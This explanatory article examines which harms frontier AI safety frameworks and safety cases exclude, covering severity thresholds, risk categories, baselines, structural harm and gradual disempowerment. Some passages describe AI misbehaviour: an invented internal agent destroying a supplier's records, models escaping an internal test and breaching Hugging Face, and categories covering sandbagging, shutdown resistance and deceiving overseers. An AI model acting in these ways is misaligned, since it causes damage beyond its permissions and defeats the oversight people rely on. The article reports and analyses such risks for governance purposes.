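# Risks left outside frontier AI safety frameworks and safety cases

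## What safety frameworks and safety cases are, and how they set their scope

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, assesses and limits the most severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and gives evidence for each step. Most large developers now publish a framework, and some have begun work on safety cases.

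Neither safety frameworks nor safety cases cover every harm an AI model can cause. Developers explicitly exclude some harms and don't mention others. The main omissions are risks from models that only the company's own staff use, effects on society as a whole, changes that other people make to a model after its release, and harms too small or too scattered to count as catastrophic. A document's scope is the harms, models, lifecycle stages and actors that the developer commits to considering. Developers, researchers and lawmakers disagree about how wide that scope should be.

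### Frontier safety frameworks

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. It proposed that a developer state in advance what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. A good policy would have five parts: limits (which observations would show that continuing is unsafe), protections (what the current safeguards must achieve), evaluation (how to catch warning signs promptly), response (whether the company is ready to pause) and accountability (how outsiders can check that the company keeps its word).

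Take, for example, a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for making biological weapons. The developer would have to make sure that no user, "internal or external", could get such help. It would also need security strong enough to stop anyone stealing the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. If the developer could not block the help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to stop building more models of that kind until it could. Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month, September 2023.

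On 21 May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which such risks would be intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The text has companies assess risk across a model's whole life and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It limits its focus to severe risks but gives no figure for what counts as "severe". The signatories also agreed to prioritize research on societal risks, but that promise is in a separate list of good practices and has no threshold attached.

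METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It covers nine elements. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

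Most of these documents centre on an if-then commitment: if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such capability levels, High and Critical, and the company first applied Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which made stronger safeguards compulsory. METR found no capability thresholds for three companies, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

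Developers revise these documents, so a statement about scope holds only for a given version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was already preparing another edition of its framework. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws. In it, the company warns that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a harm can fall inside one policy and outside the other.

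### Safety cases

Safety cases are much older than AI safety frameworks. They were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Car makers, healthcare providers and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that a chatbot cannot give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. The argument gives the reasons the claim should hold, such as that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but filters catch the requests. Evidence, such as test results, supports each step of the argument. The context specifies the conditions, such as who the users are, which tools the model can reach and which filters are running. If the context changes, the case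 may no longer hold. For example, evidence that filters work on a company's own service does not apply to a copy that someone runs at home with the filters off.

The argument is the part of a safety case that people most easily skip. Feakins and colleagues point to one published outline for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

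The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers commonly apply a framework. They test a model's capabilities, add safeguards, and then produce either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. Because the safety case comes after the other steps, it tends to have the same scope as the framework, and no one has to argue that a harm is under control if no threshold covers it.

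Engineers in other fields maintain a safety case from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly, for example, rests on choices its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases deal mostly with the decision to deploy. OpenAI has moved some way towards starting earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company wants structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Full safety cases are still a goal, which the paper calls an "aspirational north star".

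### Five ways a harm drops out

A harm falls within a framework's scope only if it passes five filters. Few developers list all five together, and some appear only in the wording of a definition.

The severity threshold is how much death, injury or loss a harm must be able to cause before the framework applies. In 2023, Anthropic set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The wording around the number can matter just as much. Anthropic required that a model cause the damage directly, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts only harm from a single incident, which excludes harm that adds up over many small events.

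Frameworks also set their scope by listing risk categories. The three most common in METR's survey are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Meta lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Cohere includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. OpenAI tests what it calls Tracked Categories at every covered deployment and ties them to required safeguards. An area must meet set criteria to become a Tracked Category. A lower tier, called Research Categories, covers areas such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which OpenAI studies to prepare for later risks. The lists also change over time. OpenAI's categories still included persuasion in the March 2025 edition of METR's survey, but no longer did by December.

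A developer must also decide at which stage of a model's life its duties begin. OpenAI's framework requires full safeguards for a model at the High level before deployment, and security controls during development. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans a release. Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, is hard to class as either development or release. Anthropic's original 2023 policy covered part of it, namely misuse by insiders and a model escaping during internal use. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had separate measures for research, internal deployment and public release.

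The fourth filter concerns the actor. Several parties may contribute to one harm: the developer, a firm that builds a product on the model, the person using it, or someone who downloads the weights and trains them further. A developer that tests only the model it ships, in the form in which it ships it, leaves the rest to others. In 2023, Anthropic set a wider scope, counting a model as dangerous if further training, added tools or better prompting could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost.

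Last comes the baseline, the state of the world against which a developer measures added risk. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Others let the baseline move. As Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes, Microsoft compares its models with whatever is currently available, including models that anyone can download, and Meta looks for outcomes that other frontier models do not already make possible. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include all four of these companies.)

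The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline can determine whether any model reaches a risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 units of added risk, and ten models are released in turn, each adding 1 unit to what the last one made possible. The fifth model reaches the threshold if risk is measured against a fixed baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, no model ever does, although the total risk has risen by 10 units. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but also raises the concern that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others press ahead. Anthropic ruled out a moving baseline in 2023, at least for rival language models, arguing that it would invite a race to the bottom.

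Some of these exclusions are explicit, meaning that the developer names a harm and states that the document does not cover it. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic describes broader societal processes in which AI plays an indirect role as important "but outside the scope of this document". Other exclusions are implicit, meaning that no definition, category or test in the document covers the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery than to other prominent risks, and neither appears among the threat models that METR lists for the twelve companies. Implicit exclusions are harder to criticize because critics must first notice that the harm is missing and then guess whether anyone meant to leave it out.

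### An invented example

In this invented example, a company sells access to one model through its own service and later also publishes the weights. Its framework applies to single events that could kill at least 1,000 people or cost at least $10 billion. The framework has three risk categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. The company tests the model before public release, but not before its staff begin to use it. It takes responsibility for its own agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and for what happens on its service, but not for copies that others have altered. It measures added risk against a baseline of the tools available in 2021.

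Four things then go wrong. A user of the service gets step-by-step help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands. Before release, an agent working inside the company breaks into a supplier's servers and destroys records, at a cost of $30 million. Over a year, several dozen users in different countries harm themselves after long conversations in which the chatbot encouraged them to do so. A criminal group retrains a downloaded copy of the model so that it no longer refuses requests, then uses it to shut down power networks, at a cost of $15 billion.

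| Harm | Severity | Category | Life stage | Actor | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Internal agent damages an outside system | removed | passes | removed | passes | passes |
| Self-harm across many users | removed | removed | passes | passes | unclear |
| Misuse of a retrained copy | passes | passes | passes | removed | passes |

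Only the biological weapon stays in scope, and that depends on the baseline. If the company compared its model with everything available today, and a rival's downloadable model already gave the same help, this harm would also be out of scope.

Only one filter excludes the retrained copy. A rule like Anthropic's on cheap further training would bring it back into scope if the retraining cost little enough. Self-harm is harder to bring into scope because the list of categories would exclude it even if the company dropped its severity threshold. Its baseline is also unclear, since it is hard to tell how many of the same people would have come to harm without the chatbot.

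The internal agent is the most arguable of the four. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real counterpart, in which models broke out of an internal test in 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing before internal use would deal with the life stage. Whether the harm then clears the severity threshold depends on whether the threshold counts the damage the agent did or the worst the same failure could have done. The $30 million in damage is far too little, but the same failure at a power grid instead of a supplier may well be enough.

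The company may still address the three harms outside its framework through other means, such as a team for users in distress, a policy on acceptable use and strict controls on its agents. Real developers divide the work this way. Microsoft sends models with low or medium scores under its framework through its general Responsible AI Program, as Bengio and colleagues record, and Anthropic presented its 2023 policy as an addition to its work on misinformation, bias and privacy. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page carried an announcement of new protections for teenagers. But the promise made in Seoul, to hold a model back if a risk stays above a threshold, doesn't cover harms outside a framework. Whether the developer has neglected such a harm depends on whether anyone tests for it under another policy, and whether the people in charge of that policy can delay a release.

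## The developers' case for a narrow scope

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that harms outside their frameworks matter. They argue that a short list of risks keeps attention on the worst outcomes, that it lets a test result trigger a particular safeguard, and that other policies already deal with the remaining harms.

### Why keep the list short

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains in a footnote that the company sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that OpenAI's wider safety work covers many smaller harms.

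Developers' attention does run short in practice. Anthropic's early policy required a full round of tests after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. The company extended this to six months in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams into frequent testing at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. Safeguards take resources too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Another risk category would have had to compete with the existing tests for staff and computers, though none of this proves that it would have made them worse.

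A short list also suits if-then commitments, which work only if a test can show whether a threshold has been reached and the result has a consequence. For each area it tracks, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed it. If so, a second report describes the ways the harm could still happen and how well each safeguard works. The group then recommends whether to deploy, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent.

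The same process would be hard to apply to a gradual loss of public trust in news, because it is unclear what score would show that a model had crossed the threshold, or which safeguard the company would then have to finish before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both point to thresholds that changed what they did. In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) against chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know what it would have built without the policy. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, whereas its general rule covers only training and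 evaluation runs.

Both companies address the harms outside their frameworks in other ways. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), now handles it through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow, and to its research on societal impacts.

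A promise to withhold a model is expensive to keep, so a company is more likely to keep it if it applies only to a few extreme dangers that staff can test for. If the promise covered every serious harm, the company would probably break or weaken it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's rules for what goes on the list are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The rewrite it announced in August does not seem to have appeared by early December, so version 2 is still the text to use.

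OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. If it finds that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it may make that capability a Tracked Category or a Research Category. It uses the Tracked Category if the risk meets five criteria.

To count a risk as "plausible," OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm. This excludes catastrophes that nobody can yet describe. The nearest example in OpenAI's text is a model that survives on its own, copies itself and gathers resources without using any of the abilities the company already tracks. Such a model would be alarming, but it is harder to explain how it would kill thousands of people without hacking or building a weapon. OpenAI moved this risk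 to the lower tier in 2025 because the threat models were not mature enough.

A risk must be **measurable**, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Nuclear risk is the clearest example of one that seems to fail this criterion. OpenAI points out that the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but the secrecy seems to count against measurability, while the physical obstacles bear more on plausibility.

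There must be a plausible threat model that ends in **severe** harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fake sexual images of real people can wreck a victim's life, but they fall well outside this definition because there is no obvious way they would lead to losses on that scale.

The outcome must be **net new**, meaning that without frontier AI, people cannot currently bring it about using existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A ransomware attack that an experienced gang could already carry out does not qualify. But OpenAI's definition also considers the scale, the cost and the attacker, so the same attack would count as new if a model let a beginner carry it out, or let the gang hit thousands of targets for the same money.

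The severe harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs, or that it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it is beyond repair, but a slow decline in people's ability to write for themselves would not, as long as schools and employers could still do something about it.

A risk must meet all five criteria, so a very high score on one does not make up for failing another. Nuclear war is about as severe as a harm can be, but nuclear capability is not a Tracked Category.

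OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, uses four tests: an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added measurability. Meta first decides which catastrophes it wants to prevent, then works backwards to the threat scenarios that could cause them, and then asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. It starts with outcomes because, in its view, capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. Under this approach, an improvement in a model's general ability matters only if it opens a path to one of the listed outcomes.

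### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI currently has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level for biology needs strong security and protections against misuse before outsiders can use it, while a model at the High level for self-improvement needs only the security controls. If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

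Capabilities that do not meet the criteria may still become Research Categories. Some need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause little direct harm but could weaken the safeguards for a Tracked Category, for example if a model deliberately underperforms in a safety test. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas and to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also lists a potential response to each, and the one for long-range autonomy refers to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

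| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in safety tests than in real use | Use test methods that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
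| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | Require safeguards that still hold, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or help with a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

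Capabilities can move between the tiers. Before 2025, OpenAI had a single category called Model Autonomy. Version 2 split it into self-improvement, which became a Tracked Category, and long-range autonomy and self-replication, which became Research Categories. OpenAI explained that self-improvement posed a distinct risk and needed different tests.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent checklist. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the document focused on the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most". If a law requires more, the company will address that in separate documents. The policy uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must state its criteria for choosing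 which catastrophic risks to assess.

The policy sets thresholds for four dangers:

- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with making new kinds
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automated research that could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power

Cyberattack, one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, has no threshold of its own here. The two companies evidently agree that the list should be short but disagree about what belongs on it.

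For the last of these thresholds, Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where very fast progress could be dangerous. For now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Its two better reasons are that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and that rapid progress there could bring on all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic also has an argument about the conduct of rival developers, but that mostly concerns how much it will do about a risk on its own rather than which risks it lists.

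Google DeepMind also sets its thresholds by starting from severe harm. It studies the paths by which a model could cause such harm and identifies the minimum capability a model would need to play a part. It presents its framework as an addition to Google's existing work on responsible AI. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, frameworks likewise focus on large-scale risks to public safety and security.

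Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, also bases its list of risks on evidence, but the list is very different. Its 2025 framework concentrates on risks that people can already observe or measure, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. It sets aside nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous models. The company argues that research on such dangers is immature and often lacks a clear threat model or well-developed methods. It also criticizes studies of biological risk for looking at whether a model gives access to information and neglecting the other steps an attacker would need to complete.

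That last complaint is reasonable, since information is only one obstacle to making a weapon. But weak evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is absent. OpenAI has also found the evidence on nuclear and autonomy risks inadequate, and it put those risks in a category for further research.

### Problems with the argument

I expect developers would find measurability the hardest criterion to defend as a test of importance, because whether a risk can be measured depends so much on circumstances.

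Whether a test exists for a risk depends on what researchers have chosen to study, which secrets they can access and which experiments they can safely run, not on how likely the harm is. A model could be just as useful to a nuclear weapons programme if its developer lacked the clearance to check. The lack of a test is a good reason not to attach an automatic trigger to a risk, but it is weak evidence that the risk is small.

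OpenAI is also willing to apply the criterion loosely. It describes the danger of self-improvement as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in capabilities, with harmful consequences that are hard to predict. The company can test the ability, for instance by checking whether a model helps each of its researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would, but it cannot test how that ability would lead to thousands of deaths. On the same reading, other harms with unpredictable consequences could qualify if someone could test the ability behind them.

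OpenAI's Research Categories partly address this problem. They include several severe risks that the company can't yet measure well, and some of the responses have a practical effect. For example, if a model might be hiding its abilities, OpenAI can assume the worst plausible score. But the framework does not require the company to measure these areas at every covered deployment, and it sets no deadline for developing a test. All five areas concern either weapons or models that escape human control, so they don't cover slow or societal harms.

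The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company needs to track risks "long before they become problems", which he regards as the whole point of a safety framework. He was writing about persuasion, but the objection applies to any risk that a framework leaves out until a mature test for it exists.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation but sets no capability tiers for it, so no test result would trigger a particular safeguard. OpenAI admits that its methods for assessing manipulation are at an early stage, and it expects to rely mainly on measures such as monitoring after deployment. A framework can therefore cover more harms, but the commitments attached to the additional ones may be weaker.

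The last criterion excludes many slow harms by definition, however large they are. If a popular chatbot gave slightly wrong advice about medicines and the errors killed 5,000 people over three years, the total would be large enough to count as severe. But the deaths would come one at a time and the company could correct the model at any point, so the harm would probably not meet the criterion.

A sensible argument for a narrow scope is that people have time to notice and correct a harm that builds up slowly, whereas a pandemic may leave no second chance. This works only if somebody is watching for the slow harm and has the power to act. They also need to look early, because a harm that is easy to reverse in its first year may be impossible to reverse in its tenth.

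Even for harms on the list, tests trigger fixed actions less reliably than the argument suggests. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. By February 2026, its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

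The actions set out in the frameworks have also become less fixed. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version has public goals that the company says are not hard commitments, although it promises to delay development in certain situations. Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman finds the structure of version 2 more sensible than version 1's, but notes that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. He thinks this leaves the framework without much of a commitment.

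Astra was a real test of the fixed actions, and the results were mixed. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, apparently before finishing the update. The threshold did affect what the company did. In August it had kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter security requirements, though it was still defining and introducing those requirements at the time.

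The breach of Hugging Face's systems involved an escaped model that OpenAI had not been monitoring because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so a longer list of harms would not have helped, but the short list did not ensure that the company focused on the right place either. OpenAI later called for a "broader approach" than its current framework, by which it meant safeguards across training and deployment, and did not propose any new categories of harm.

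The developers' claim that other policies cover the remaining risks is the hardest part of their case to check. The measures OpenAI lists for persuasion mostly govern how its models behave and how people use them. Anthropic's policy mentions its Usage Policy and societal impacts research in one sentence. Neither framework states how severe a harm would have to become before the staff responsible for these other policies could delay a release.

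## The case for including societal and structural harm

Most developers leave discrimination, job losses and damage to democracy to policies outside their frameworks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that these harms belong in the frameworks, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. They wrote the paper at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity to help companies and governments set the thresholds that the Seoul signatories had promised.

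Their definition of an intolerable risk is much wider than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It covers inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes to a society's values, and severe harm to public safety and human rights. The harm can come from misuse or a system failure, or build up through a chain of related events without any single disaster.

They argue that frameworks built around sudden catastrophes concentrate on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities, which takes attention away from the harm that present models already do. They also argue that these frameworks leave out long-term effects, such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms, and so let the industry avoid responsibility for them. The group's first draft, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious users could exploit. They widened the paper after workshops and outside comments,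 having decided that the most likely of the less visible harms would come from the combined effect of AI systems working in critical fields.

### Which societal harms fit a threshold

Discrimination is fairly easy to test for. Raman and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that compares how often a system produces a good outcome for different groups and treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a sign of little disparity. If a bank's loan-screening model approves 60% of applicants from one group but only 42% from another group with similar finances, the ratio is 0.7, which is outside that range. They warn that the comparison means little unless auditors also check people who belong to several groups at once. A model could treat women and older people each fairly on average and still turn down too many older women.

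A minority of frameworks already include such harms. Cohere's covers unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation, and Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for both. A model crosses their threshold for sexual abuse material and other illegal "toxic" content if it complies with requests to generate it. Read literally, one successful request would be enough, which is far lower than a threshold of thousands of deaths. These two harms are easier to include than most societal harms because the law often forbids them already and testers can look for them in a model's outputs.

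A threshold for job losses is harder to define. The proposed threshold is a system that could displace a "substantial" number of jobs without adequate remedies, such as a basic income, and so leave large groups of people unable to support themselves. The paper doesn't give a figure for "substantial". Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on tax and welfare policy, so the same model could be tolerable in one country but not in another.

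The paper criticizes existing frameworks for leaving out democratic decline but does not give it a threshold of its own. It covers democratic decline under persuasion and manipulation, where the threshold requires misinformation that causes *immediate* severe harm. A slow loss of trust in elections would probably not meet that threshold. The paper also leaves environmental damage out of its scope, although it warns readers not to dismiss the problem.

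The developers' point about measurability therefore has some force for employment and democracy. It has much less force for discrimination.

A framework can also include a harm without committing the developer to withhold a model over it. Raman and colleagues want some thresholds to trigger closer risk management instead of a halt. If the danger depends on where people use a model, a developer or regulator could restrict that use, for example by keeping the model out of lending decisions, and let development continue. This partly answers the worry that a longer list of harms would make frameworks too burdensome to follow.

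### What makes a risk structural

It is hard to set a threshold for harm to employment or democracy, partly because their decline rarely has a single cause. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to describe such cases. Most people at the time divided the dangers of AI into misuse, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads the road.

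Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one person or system. They lead people to ask whether someone could have stopped the video's maker, or whether a more careful engineer could have prevented the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in cases where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

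One example given of structural harm is the European railway system before the First World War. Railway timetables depended so closely on one another that governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, but they changed the choices governments faced.

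AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which relies on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles much easier to track, a government might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, which could start a war that involves no AI system.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched those brakes off because they feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

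The Uber case shows why it is difficult to treat structural risk as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries. Calling a harm structural can also affect who gets blamed. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. But at Uber there were both bad incentives and a bad decision about the brakes, so a developer that calls a harm structural still has to examine its own contribution.

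### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take structural risk to its furthest point. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI system trying to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
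2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than humans do.
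5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may eventually struggle to meet their basic needs.

The second step is unusual because people seldom notice influence that they exert without trying. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money by working and spend it. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, where they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can act more independently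 of them.

People might notice what is happening and still find it hard to stop. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the government pays an income to everyone who loses their job to AI, it prevents poverty but leaves those people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

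The usual statistics might look good throughout. In a milder version of the scenario, called relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, called absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

The first half of the argument rests on familiar ideas about why governments and companies respond to the people they need, and the oil states are a real but imperfect precedent. The later steps are forecasts, and nobody has observed anything like the end point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption needs defending because AI companies rely on courts, power grids and paying customers. If those failed early, AI progress might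 stall before people had lost control for good. The objection is weaker against the milder version, in which the economy keeps growing and institutions seem to work well.

### One chain of cause and effect

In this invented example, a country has 10,000 firms, each employing 1,000 people at $50,000 a year. The government taxes wages and profits at 20%. Five AI developers each supply a fifth of the firms with models that handle invoices, answer customers and write routine reports. Over several years, every firm replaces first 40% and then 80% of its staff. For simplicity, the economy does not grow, the former staff find no other work, and each dollar saved on wages becomes profit for the firms or their AI suppliers.

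| | At the start | 40% replaced | 80% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People employed | 10 million | 6 million | 2 million |
| Total wages | $500 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion |
| Total profits | $100 billion | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| Tax from wages | $100 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax from profits | $20 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 83% | 50% | 17% |

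The government still collects $120 billion, so its budget looks healthy, but most of the money now comes from the owners of companies rather than from 10 million workers. A minister deciding between better schools and cheaper electricity for data centres therefore has less financial reason to choose the schools. Strikes have also lost most of their force. People can still vote, but the government has less to lose by disappointing them.

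None of the five developers would find this harm by testing its own model. A test for dangerous capabilities would show whether the model can help with a weapon, which is unrelated to invoices. A test for misalignment would find nothing wrong, because each model does what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even when every AI system meets its assigned goals. Monitoring for misuse would find only lawful customers. In the first stage, each firm cuts 400 jobs, which harms those workers but falls far below any framework's severity threshold.

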